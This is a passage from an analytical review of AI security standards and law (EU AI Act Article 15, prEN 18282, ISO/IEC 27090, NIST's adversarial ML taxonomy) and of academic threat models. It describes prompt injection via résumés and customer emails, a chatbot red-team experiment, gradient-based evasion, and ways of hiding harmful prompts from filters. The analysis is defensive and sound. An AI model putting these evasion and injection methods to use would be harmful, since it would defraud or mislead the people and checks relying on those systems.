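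It is less clear whether the paragraph covers theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads Article 15 as requiring a deployed system to resist interference, and finds no duty to prevent theft or copying of the model. That reading fits the first step, because copying a model does not change its outputs. But the paragraph's list includes "confidentiality attacks", which the supporting European draft standard defines to include model theft. A provider that follows the draft would have to consider theft even if a court later preferred the narrower reading.

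The duties do not yet apply. The original date for AI in regulated products was 2 August 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the dates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems on the list of uses now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

### The draft European standard, prEN 18282

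CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, are writing the draft standard prEN 18282 at the Commission's request. EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard for Article 15(5), but prEN 18282 will become one if the Commission cites the finished text.

The scope of CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) repeats the list of attacks from Article 15(5) almost word for word. According to the scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a vulnerability-related goal. The contents list shows how a provider would work through the draft.

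| Clause | What the provider does | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sets up a framework linking threats, vulnerabilities and measures | 1 page |
| 6 | Describes the system's context, assets and operating conditions | 2 pages |
| 7 | Identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities | 1 page |
| 8 | Identifies threats | 2 pages |
| 9 | Decides which risks matter and which to accept | 1 page |
| 10 | Selects and applies measures against each type of attack | 12 pages |
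| 11 | Tests the system | 3 pages |
| 12 | Documents all of this | 4 pages |

Clause 10 has separate subclauses on data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and each of these is divided according to the Act's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". Threats to generative AI are covered in one short subclause without those divisions. The most obvious attack on a résumé screener built on a language model is an instruction hidden in a résumé, and the draft gives it far less space than poisoning.

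Clause 11 is more specific than anything in EN 304 223. It has separate headings for tests of poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks, for red-team exercises, and for assumptions about what the attacker knows. An assessor could ask whether a provider tested against an attacker who had a copy of the model or only against one who could query it. However, the subclause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long in both the CEN-CENELEC text and the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That leaves little room for pass marks covering five families of attack and every kind of high-risk system. Some criteria may be in clause 10, next to the measures they concern.

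The introduction also allows a provider to substitute another technique for one it can't reasonably implement, if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. It states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risk and that the measures don't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. The draft doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity, so a provider needs other standards for the servers that run its model.

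In some places the draft's definitions go further than the Act. Article 15(5) describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, while the draft also includes manipulation of data that a system uses or retrieves after training, such as a false entry planted in a document store. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection. Its definitions of data poisoning and model theft are adapted from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so agreement between the two texts on those points is weak evidence that either is right.

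The definition of cybersecurity risk fits the Act poorly. A note explains the term as harm to "an organization", but the Act defines risk to cover harm in general, and Article 15 exists largely to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. If an applicant manipulates a résumé screener, this may harm the other applicants while the employer loses very little. A provider that counted only its own or its customer's losses would underestimate this attack. The introduction does mention harm to fundamental rights, so CEN and CENELEC may intend providers to count that harm too.

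CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and comments closed in July. iTeh Standards lists 27 August 2025 as the due date for that stage and 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* also lists it as a draft. If CEN and CENELEC keep to the January date, providers of recruitment systems will have the final text for less than eleven months before their duties begin, and the Commission will use part of that time to decide whether to cite it.

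### The charge of vagueness and the reply

Legal reviewers have criticised Article 15 for giving providers too little to test against. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpreted the article's wording and compared it with machine learning research to inform the standards, Commission guidelines and benchmarks that would have to fill the gaps. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reviewed the Act's treatment of robustness and the standards planned to support it. They point out that the article contains no parameters, metrics or thresholds and that, according to the Act itself, measurement methods are still missing. Both reviews analyse law and research literature and include no data on how providers have coped.

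Tamponi and colleagues do not, however, want the same number applied to every system. They argue that "robust" means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two published studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. One team looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested its model against six attack methods, each at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, trained its model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, and tested it on images from the United States. Both teams used the same score, which measures how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases. If a standard had required the kidney team's tests for both, the tuberculosis team would have learned how its model handles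 deliberate attacks, but not how it performs on a different population.

The example is stronger for robustness than for cybersecurity, because only the kidney study involved an attacker. A provider can't drop security tests just because its last problem was a change of population. But which attacks to test still depends on the system, for example small changes to pixels for a scanner or hidden text for a résumé screener.

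The other argument against fixed numbers is that they go out of date. Tamponi and colleagues cite evidence that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while standards take years to revise. They propose general standards for principles and vocabulary, more detailed ones for each field, and a repository of tests that providers can add to between official updates. They consider the planned standards too general to meet the Commission's request for concrete, verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options. They also object that a report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, calls for a small number of requirements that fit every sector and are still prescriptive enough to apply.

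### "Appropriate" cybersecurity for a résumé screener

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act into a checklist of questions for providers. The questions for Article 15 are which indicators the provider used to assess cybersecurity, which thresholds for those indicators show an appropriate level, and whether any EU-approved benchmarks exist. The Act does not specify the indicators or thresholds, or identify any such benchmarks.

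The same threshold gives much weaker protection when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose the provider of a résumé screener chooses as its indicator the share of manipulated résumés that reach the shortlist undeservedly, and sets the threshold at 5%. At that rate, an applicant who can apply only once has a 1 in 20 chance of success. If a regulator applies the same 5% to a system that accepts unlimited attempts, and each attempt succeeds independently, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The threshold's meaning also depends on what follows a success. A recruiter who interviews everyone on the shortlist may notice the deception, but nobody has that opportunity if the system sends out job offers automatically.

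The test set matters as much as the percentage. A provider could reach 5% against a published list of hidden instructions by filtering exactly those phrases, and an applicant could get past the filter by rewording one. Somebody would have to replace the list regularly to keep the percentage meaningful, which is hard to do in a standard that national bodies have to approve.

But the critics are right about what happens without a threshold. Two providers could sell similar screeners for similar jobs, one with a success rate of 1% and the other with 20%, and each call its level appropriate. A regulator who objected would have no agreed measure to cite.

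A standard could reduce this problem without setting the same pass mark for every system. It could require the provider to state, before testing, what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets, which attacks the provider will run and what failure rate it will tolerate. The provider would then have to report the result and explain why that rate is acceptable for the system's use. Standards for particular fields could add minimum values where experience supports them. The headings in clause 11 of prEN 18282 suggest that CEN and CENELEC have begun to take this approach, but whether a provider can fail will depend on the text under those headings.

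Other attempts to make Article 15 testable have the same problem. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links the Act's requirements to verification methods. Under resilience, for example, an assessor checks whether the provider has exposed the system to extreme loads, monitors changes in incoming data, and has tested recovery by deliberately causing faults. These checks can reveal that a provider skipped a test, but a provider that ran the test and did badly could still answer yes. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) instead links the Act's principles to existing benchmarks for language models, and treats resistance to cyberattack as a requirement separate from general robustness. Benchmark scores can show that one model did better than another, but the law doesn't state which score is enough.

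ETSI will face this choice in TS 104 216, its planned specification for checking conformity with EN 304 223. An assessor can check the required documents by reading them, but would have to run a test to check whether a system withstands adversarial attacks. ETSI would have to specify which attacks to run, how many attempts to allow and what success rate to tolerate, or leave these decisions to each assessor. Passing would show conformity with EN 304 223, but not with Article 15.

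### Audits of coverage

The most detailed audit of AI guidance, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025), examines three documents that are more general than those from ISO and ETSI. They are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI published in 2020. The researchers chose them from 16 frameworks that an earlier review had identified.

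Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read each document line by line and recorded "security concerns", which they defined as recommendations or policies that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. They noted the phrase at fault for each concern and dropped any concerns they could not agree on. Four industry experts then reviewed the findings. The team sorted the final 136 concerns by cause: data exposure, controls that nobody could enforce, processes with missing steps, and ambiguous wording.

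The researchers gave each concern a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two for a risk score of up to 20. They calculated several indices from these judgements. They report that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the ICO toolkit remain unresolved. ALTAI scored worst on exposure to attack, at 0.51 on the team's index. These figures come from the first version of the preprint, dated February 2025, and Madhavan and colleagues revised the preprint that July.

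The percentages are shares of the problems that the auditors found in a document, so the NIST framework's 69.23% doesn't mean that it fails to stop 69% of attacks. The two decimal places also suggest more precision than the method can provide. With at most 136 concerns in total, 69.23% must be 9 out of 13 or a multiple of it, such as 18 out of 26, and each item rests on a judgement about wording. The researchers agreed closely, with scores between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they applied their definitions in the same way, but not that the concerns lead to harm.

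The method may also favour short texts over careful ones. An auditor who must name the phrase at fault can record a badly worded control more easily than an attack the document never mentions. The category for missing steps covers some omissions, but only where the text starts to describe a process. The total of 136 isn't obviously high, since an earlier study that Madhavan and colleagues cite found 148 issues in three digital compliance standards.

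Madhavan and colleagues object to organisations using the three frameworks for security. They acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards, and they do not claim that any of the three fails at its original purpose. Their narrower objection to using the frameworks for security is persuasive, because completing ALTAI's checklist does not in itself protect a company's model. The audit provides no evidence about ISO/IEC 27090 or EN 304 223, which came later and deal with attacks directly.

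Most of the available criticism of ISO/IEC 27090 comes from one commentator, who wrote before the standard was published. In ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, he compares the standard with a list of severe risks from a study of more than 200 AI experts and finds those risks missing. Many of them concern society at large, so their absence is weak evidence about whether the standard protects an organisation's model. Reviewers' conclusions about coverage depend heavily on the list they use. A list of attack techniques would test a security standard more fairly than a list of AI risks in general.

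### Turning guidance into executable rules

One remedy for differing interpretations of guidance is to write it so that a computer can apply it. *Policy Cards* (2025) notes that the NIST framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, define what information must exist but give it no machine-readable form. The paper proposes giving each AI agent a structured file that links every rule and control to measurable evidence, so that software can check claims of compliance.

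Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, go further and calculate how exposed a system is to particular attacks. They start from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems and of ways to mitigate them. An assessment has four stages:

1. The assessor collects evidence from the project, such as configuration files, lists of software components and scan reports.
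2. Using a written scale, the assessor scores each control from 0 to 3.
3. The program works out the strength of each ATLAS mitigation from those scores.
4. For each attack technique, it gives a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the controls leave the technique easiest to carry out.

Anyone can trace a result back to the file it came from. Huang and colleagues also proved mathematically that the program always returns a level on the scale and that a stronger control never makes an attack look more feasible.

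They tried the method on five open-source projects, setting a group of controls to the top score in each and running the program again. A combined index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, a tool for running models, and from 324 to 266 for the Cassava Example project. In KServe, the number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from 2 to 9. The highest risk in each project did not change, because it depended on controls outside the group.

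The direction of these changes is not evidence that the controls work, because Huang and colleagues raised the scores themselves and had already proved that higher scores cannot increase feasibility. The unchanged worst case is more useful because it shows that the program does not reward a company for strengthening the wrong controls. In separate tests, they added component lists and automatic security scans to copies of the projects to check that the scores responded to engineering work. They did not attack any of the systems, and they state that the method does not estimate how often attacks happen.

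Their comparison of existing approaches also deserves some caution, because they chose the criteria and their own method gets the best rating on every one. They rate the NIST framework and the UK's machine-learning security principles as highly dependent on the assessor, with no executable rules and no separate treatment of each attack. Under their method, people still decide how to score a control and which controls support which ATLAS mitigation. Executable rules make those decisions visible and repeatable, so two assessors with the same evidence should reach the same result, but that result may be wrong if the mapping is wrong.

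A program could check much of EN 304 223, such as whether a company keeps logs, has an inventory or has revoked the credentials of a retired system, but it could not determine whether the support assistant's refund permissions suit its function.

### Pace and openness

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and took about four years. That isn't exceptionally slow, since an ISO standard usually takes three years or more, according to ISO27001security. But the technology it addresses changed a good deal in the meantime. By April 2026, Nannini and colleagues were describing the large-scale use of agents in customer service, recruitment and infrastructure management, with agents sending emails, processing refunds and changing code.

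| Date | Standards and law | AI systems and research |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Work on ISO/IEC 27090 begins | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | CEN and CENELEC accept the Commission's request for AI Act standards | Greshake and colleagues publish attacks by indirect prompt injection |
| 2024 | EU adopts the AI Act | |
| April 2025 | Original deadline for the AI Act standards; ETSI publishes TS 104 223 | |
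| July 2025 | Comments close on the full draft of ISO/IEC 27090 | |
| December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223 | |
| By April 2026 | Drafting of prEN 18282 continues | Researchers and OWASP publish classifications of attacks on agents |
| May 2026 | Enquiry on prEN 18282 opens | |
| October 2026 | ISO publishes ISO/IEC 27090 | |
| January 2027 | Planned publication of prEN 18282 | |

Parts of a standard can stay current even when the process is slow. The ISO committee included prompt injection, although the best-known paper on the indirect form appeared after the project began. The names of attack families and advice to limit a system's permissions stay useful for years. Test inputs and success rates go out of date much faster, which supports the case for keeping them outside the main text.

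ISO published the standard fifteen months after comments on the full draft closed. Changes during that period reached readers only if the committee made them late in the process. ETSI took less than a year to turn the UK's code into a European Standard, but an organisation writing a standard from scratch probably couldn't work as quickly.

European work on agents shows the same delay. Nannini and colleagues report that a survey of attacks on agents and OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agentic applications came too late for the drafting cycle of prEN 18282. No heading in the enquiry draft's table of contents mentions agents, though the draft does flag open-ended code execution as a risk, according to Nannini and colleagues. They also argue that a standard for systems with tools will have to require privilege limits enforced outside the model, such as a refund limit in the payment system.

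To save time, CEN and CENELEC allow six of the most delayed drafts to be published directly after a positive enquiry vote, without the second formal vote that normally follows. Their target is the last quarter of 2026. Providers get the text sooner, but there is one less chance to correct it, and an early mistake could have serious consequences because providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law.

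Outsiders have had trouble checking the standards during drafting. When Nannini and colleagues wrote, most of the drafts were confidential, so they could describe them only from their known scope and by reasoning from the Act. Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright restricts access even to finished standards, so researchers often use other definitions of robustness. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, asked for more openness in AI standard-setting. Wider access to drafts would help security, because the people who publish new attacks could point out any that the drafts don't cover before the vote.

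### Whether adopting a standard reduces attacks

None of these reviews compares organisations that adopted a standard with similar ones that did not, so they can show where a text is vague or incomplete but not how many attacks it prevents. ISO/IEC 27090 has been available for less than two months, which is too short a time to judge its effect. EN 304 223 has existed for a year, but companies need time to apply it before anyone can count incidents.

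The nearest evidence is a small experiment with a chatbot much like the support assistant. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) combined several existing guides into a six-phase assessment and applied it to a fictional company's chatbot, which read customers' emails and ran on Llama-3-8b, a small openly available model. They wrote 50 hostile prompts in five categories and ran each three times. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the model left its role, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content.

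Before any changes, 80% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 15% after Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the text of emails. For attacks hidden in retrieved documents, it fell from 75% to 10%. Some of the category figures must be rounded or come from a different count, because 30 trials cannot produce exactly 75% or 85%.

The result suggests that an organised assessment can lead a team to add useful defences to an unprotected system. It doesn't isolate the effect of the assessment, since an engineer who had never seen it might have added the same markers. The experiment also gives no result for an attacker who knew about the new defences and rewrote the prompts to get past them. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz name the reliance on a single sandbox case as a main limitation and rate the remaining risk as medium.

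A study of adoption would have to follow real organisations and count attempted as well as successful attacks, because a company that starts keeping the logs ETSI requires will probably discover attacks it used to miss. Its recorded incidents could rise in the first year even if its protection had improved. Researchers would also have to account for companies with larger security teams being more likely to adopt a standard. An outside team could avoid both problems by running the same attacks on each company's system before and after adoption, and on systems at companies that had not yet adopted the standard.

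## Academic threat models and formal results

An outside team that wants to run the same attacks on several companies' systems first has to define what counts as the same attack. Researchers do this with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do. In adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, a threat model usually comes with a numerical test of success, so that a second team can repeat the attack and compare results.

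### The parts of a threat model

The attacker's **goal** can be untargeted or targeted. Someone who attacks a car's camera system may want it to misread a stop sign as anything else (untargeted) or specifically as a speed-limit sign (targeted). Targeted attacks are harder, so a defence that stops them may still fail against untargeted ones.

An attacker's **knowledge** ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and knows how the defence works, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Researchers often assume a white-box attacker even when they doubt that a real one would have the weights, because a defence that holds against this attacker should also hold against anyone who knows less. Surveys and incident records are needed to establish how often real attackers have white-box access.

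**Capability** sets the limits on what the attacker can do. In an attack on an image classifier, the limit might be how far each pixel can change. In poisoning, it is often the share of training data the attacker controls, and in model extraction, it is often the number of queries the attacker can make.

The **test of success** expresses the goal as a measurable quantity, such as the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

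### Evasion

The usual formal version of evasion starts from an input x with correct label y and a model f. A loss function L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in which no pixel changes by more than ε

The bound ε is a proxy for the requirement that a person not notice the change. Researchers often set ε at 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps on the 256-step scale that ordinary image files use.

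Suppose a retailer uses a classifier to judge from four-pixel photographs whether returned goods are damaged. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 1. A score above zero means "damaged". The goods in this photograph are undamaged, but the customer wants the classifier to label them "damaged".

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
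|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Original brightness | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.700 | −0.100 |
| Altered brightness | 0.631 | 0.369 | 0.531 | 0.669 | 0.148 |

The customer brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others, each by the full 0.031. The score rises by 0.031 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.248, and the answer changes to "damaged". The standard logistic loss rises from 0.64 to 0.77, the highest value possible within the bound.

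This attack worked because the original score was already close to zero. Real photographs have far more pixels, so small changes to each one can add up to a large change in the score. With 10,000 pixels and weights of 0.01 or −0.01, the same bound lets the customer raise the score by 3.1. That is enough to raise the classifier's estimated probability of damage from 18% to 83%.

A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, so the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has moved past the bound, and repeats the whole process.

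The bound makes results comparable, but real attackers don't have to stay within it. The customer could photograph a different, broken item. A limit on brightness changes also doesn't apply to a spammer who misspells words to get past the filter in front of the support assistant, and there is no agreed distance between two emails that could serve as ε.

### Membership inference

Researchers usually state membership inference as a guessing game:

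1. A tester picks a record, such as one support ticket, and tosses a coin.
2. On heads, the tester trains the model with the ticket in the training data. On tails, the tester leaves it out.
3. The attacker gets the ticket and access to the model, and guesses whether the ticket was in the data.
4. The tester repeats the game with many records.

Scoring an attack by how far its accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from random guessing can hide the worst leaks. Suppose 10,000 tickets were in the training data and 10,000 were not. One attack identifies 100 of the training tickets with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, which gives an accuracy of 50.25%. Another is right 60% of the time in both groups but is never certain about any ticket. The second attack scores higher, even though the first exposes 100 customers with certainty.

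A better score is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The tester lets the attacker wrongly name, say, 0.1% of the tickets that were not in the data, and counts how many of the tickets that were in the data the attacker finds within that limit. The first attack finds 1% of them with no false positives. The second can stay within the limit only by naming almost no tickets.

The game also starts from even odds that a record is in the training data, which a real attacker rarely has. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's 100,000 customers have tickets in the training data, and that an attack finds 10% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 100 people correctly and 990 wrongly. An attacker who wants to embarrass one particular customer would learn little from this.

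Differential privacy is a defence against membership inference with a general proof, which defences against evasion mostly lack. It adds calibrated noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. At a common setting (a privacy parameter of 1, in the strict form of the definition), no attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find more than about 0.27% of the training records, whatever the attacker knows. The guarantee applies to the unit the designers chose, so if they protect single tickets, a customer who wrote thirty of them has weaker protection. The noise usually makes the model less accurate.

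### Why a defence needs a stated attacker

Evasion defences had a poor record in the field's early years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors claimed white-box robustness for all nine and had tested them against gradient-based attacks.

Seven of the nine defences stopped gradient-based attacks mainly by making the gradient useless. Some passed the image through a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness so that the gradient changed with every run, and some chained so many computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Attackers who followed the gradient failed to find images that would fool the model, although such images still existed within the bound.

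Athalye and colleagues wrote a new attack for each obstacle. Against defences that cleaned up the image before classifying it, they ran the cleaning step normally to get the model's answer, but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so the approximate gradient was accurate enough for the attack. They averaged the gradient over many runs to attack defences that used randomness.

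Six of the seven defences that depended on broken gradients failed completely, with accuracy under attack between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images until it classifies them correctly. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy, the second under a tighter bound.

Athalye and colleagues tested each defence against the attacker its paper had specified, with the same knowledge and the same bound on changes to the images. If they had allowed larger changes, the defence's inventors could have replied that they never claimed to stop those. The team also left out a tenth defence because its inventors claimed only black-box security, which a white-box attack can't refute. If a company advertises a filter as "robust against adversarial inputs" without specifying an attacker, nobody can refute the claim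 in this way.

All nine sets of inventors had stated what kind of attacker they assumed, but most tested their defences wrongly, by running existing attacks instead of designing one for the defence in question. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. For the support assistant, a non-adaptive test sends a published list of hostile emails through the filter. In an adaptive test, somebody reads the filter's rules and writes emails to get past them. The 15% success rate that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz measured on their defended chatbot came from a non-adaptive test.

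Some test results show that the attack was too weak, even when the defence seems to hold. An attacker with the model's weights should do at least as well as one without them, and an attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed. If either result is missing, testers need to improve the attack before anyone can credit the defence. An assessor could check a company's test report for these problems without attacking the system.

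Testing can disprove a claim of robustness with one working attack, but it can't prove the claim even with a hundred failed ones. An adaptive attacker's measured success rate is therefore a minimum that a more skilled attacker may exceed.

### From research terms to NIST's taxonomy

NIST uses this vocabulary from research papers in its attack taxonomy, which is written for organisations. NIST (2019) described the first draft, published that October, as a step towards securing applications of AI. A draft in a new series replaced it in March 2023. NIST published a full version in January 2024 and the current edition in March 2025. The current edition restructured the part on generative AI and added an index of attacks. It is largely a literature review, and its references fill more than 40 pages.

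The part on predictive AI is organized like an academic threat model, with headings for the stage of learning, the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the type of data. Vassilev and colleagues divide evasion into white-box and black-box attacks and give black-box evasion its own identifier. The part on generative AI has the same headings for stage, goals and capabilities but none for knowledge, possibly because an attacker who types English sentences to a chatbot often needs no technical knowledge of the model.

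The index groups attacks by the attacker's goal, so a single technique can appear several times. Prompt injection has one identifier, NISTAML.018, but appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Model poisoning has three identifiers, for attacks on availability, on integrity and through the supply chain. A security team that records only "model poisoning" therefore doesn't specify which of the three it means.

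Standards adopt the names of attacks from academic papers more readily than the numbers. NIST's outline for predictive systems cites the identifiers, and the draft standard prEN 18282 uses the same families of attack. Standards usually leave out the bound, the number of queries and the false-positive rate given in the papers. ETSI's broad definition of an adversarial attack applies to every kind of system but doesn't specify anything an assessor could measure.

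The 2025 edition is weakest on agents, whose security it discusses in less than a page. If a hostile email gets an agent to issue a refund, the closest entry is indirect prompt injection as an integrity violation. The same entry covers a hidden sentence that makes a chatbot summarise a web page wrongly, although that attack moves no money.

The draft successor, Special Publication 2400-102 (Hamin et al., 9 November 2026), addresses this gap with the separate index of agentic attacks that NIST had announced. It keeps the basic scheme, and its abstract matches the 2025 one almost word for word. It also moves the taxonomy into the Special Publication series, which includes SP 800-53. The agentic index could still change after the comment period, so organisations that need stable identifiers should keep citing the 2025 edition until NIST publishes the final text.

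### The NIST proof

Most research on attacks is experimental, but NIST bases part of its advice on a theorem. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are rules and filters meant to stop a model from doing what its operator forbids. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and the first author of the 2025 taxonomy. The preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) set out the proof, and the peer-reviewed magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026.

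The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, according to which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, from 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. The preprint makes these assumptions:

- An organisation has a policy that makes some prompts unacceptable.
- Guardrails are computations. Vassilev models them as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify.
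- In the ideal case, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited.

Vassilev first shows that there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it, tell the model to ignore that sentence, and so produce a longer one. The main proof then takes five steps:

1. Choose a large number n, such as one million. There are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many unacceptable prompts can therefore only come from programs longer than n bits.
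2. Write a search program that goes through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that some prompt x needs a program longer than n bits, and it outputs x.
3. The search program is short. Writing down the number one million takes only 20 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length however large n is.
4. If the search ever stopped, a program shorter than n bits would have output x. That contradicts the statement the checker had just accepted.
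5. So the search never stops, and there are true statements that the checker can never verify.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That conclusion does not follow from the five steps, because the statements that the checker can't verify are about how long a program has to be to produce a given prompt. A filter only has to determine whether the prompt breaks the policy.

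A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" shows the gap. There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and no checker can verify every truth about the programs that would produce them. Yet one line of code can enforce the policy without error. A system that refuses every prompt is another counterexample, since no adversarial prompt gets past it.

The preprint's definitions add to the difficulty. Vassilev defines the set of unacceptable prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by definition nothing in the set gets through. The security problem is the difference between what an organisation wants to block and what its filter blocks, and the proof has no term for that difference. The search in step 2 also has to list the unacceptable prompts, which requires a program that can recognise them. Searching all strings instead would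 remove that requirement, but then the argument would hardly involve the policy.

Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, and in principle a large enough table could hold the right answer for each, so logic alone can't rule out a perfect filter. In one of this version's two cases, the statement about program length is false, yet Vassilev counts the checker's refusal to accept it as satisfying a theorem about unprovable truths. His practical point, that nobody can test every prompt, is sounder, but it rests on counting and doesn't depend on Gödel. With 95 printable characters, there are about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ possible prompts of just 100 characters.

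### Narrower results about filters

Other theorems address more directly whether a filter can work. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run on a computer. The guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. The paper proves that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm can be both when "dangerous" depends on what a program does. It also proves that no finite blacklist is sound, because there are infinitely many ways to write a program with the same effect.

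A system that refuses everything is not a counterexample to the theorem, because it is sound but not complete, and a counterexample would have to be both. The theorem matters for an agent that writes and runs its own code, but much less for the support assistant, whose riskiest action is a refund request with an amount in it. Any payment system can correctly check every time whether that amount exceeds €50. Designers can therefore avoid the theorem's limit by giving an agent a few simple actions instead of a general-purpose computer.

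*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) deals with filters that screen prompts before they reach the model. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message cryptographically so that nobody can read it without a set amount of computing time. If such puzzles exist, an attacker can use them to disguise harmful prompts as innocent ones, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell them apart. Roughly, this is because only the model has enough time to solve the puzzle.

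The theorem shows that some model with this weakness exists, and the paper acknowledges that the model it constructs may behave in a contrived way. Customers are unlikely to send cryptographic puzzles to a support desk. But the result still shows a weakness in a common design, in which a filter uses much less computing power than the model it protects. It doesn't rule out an effective filter with as much computing power as the model.

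### Continuous monitoring and updating

NIST draws three recommendations from Vassilev's proof. Organisations should employ red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission, to look for new adversarial prompts. Organisations should keep updating the guardrails against what the red teams find. They should also limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly.

If Vassilev is right that every finite set of guardrails has a gap, then updated guardrails have one too, because they are also a finite set. It would follow that updates never close every gap, but not that they make attacks rarer or harder. Vassilev writes only that adding newly found prompts to the policy "may be effective", since a prompt that got past the old policy may fail against the new one. None of his theorems covers how much an update helps.

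Practical experience gives better support for repeated testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, ran experiments on hijacking agents with malicious instructions in the data they read. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that the centre found it important to keep improving its evaluations and to adapt them to weaknesses that might not yet be known. The history of evasion defences also supports repeated testing, since six of them failed completely within months of being accepted.

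NIST's stated aim is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. Whether updates achieve that depends on how quickly attackers can find the next prompt, which has to be measured. Limiting the damage an exploit can do has a more predictable effect. If the payment system caps refunds at €50, a prompt that takes two days to find is hardly worth the effort unless the attacker can use it many times. A limit on refunds per customer makes repeated use harder.

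### A threat model for the support assistant

A formal threat model for refund fraud by email could look like this:

- **Goal:** obtain a refund that the company's written policy doesn't allow.
- **Knowledge:** the attacker knows that a language model handles the emails and can read its replies, but has neither the weights nor the system prompt.
- **Capability:** the attacker can send up to 20 emails, from any addresses, and can't log in to any company system.
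- **Success:** the payment system pays out at least one undue refund in the course of the 20 emails.

The company could then claim that every strategy within these limits has at most a 1% chance of success, and that the assistant still settles at least 95% of genuine requests correctly. Without the second condition, the company could meet the first by switching off refunds.

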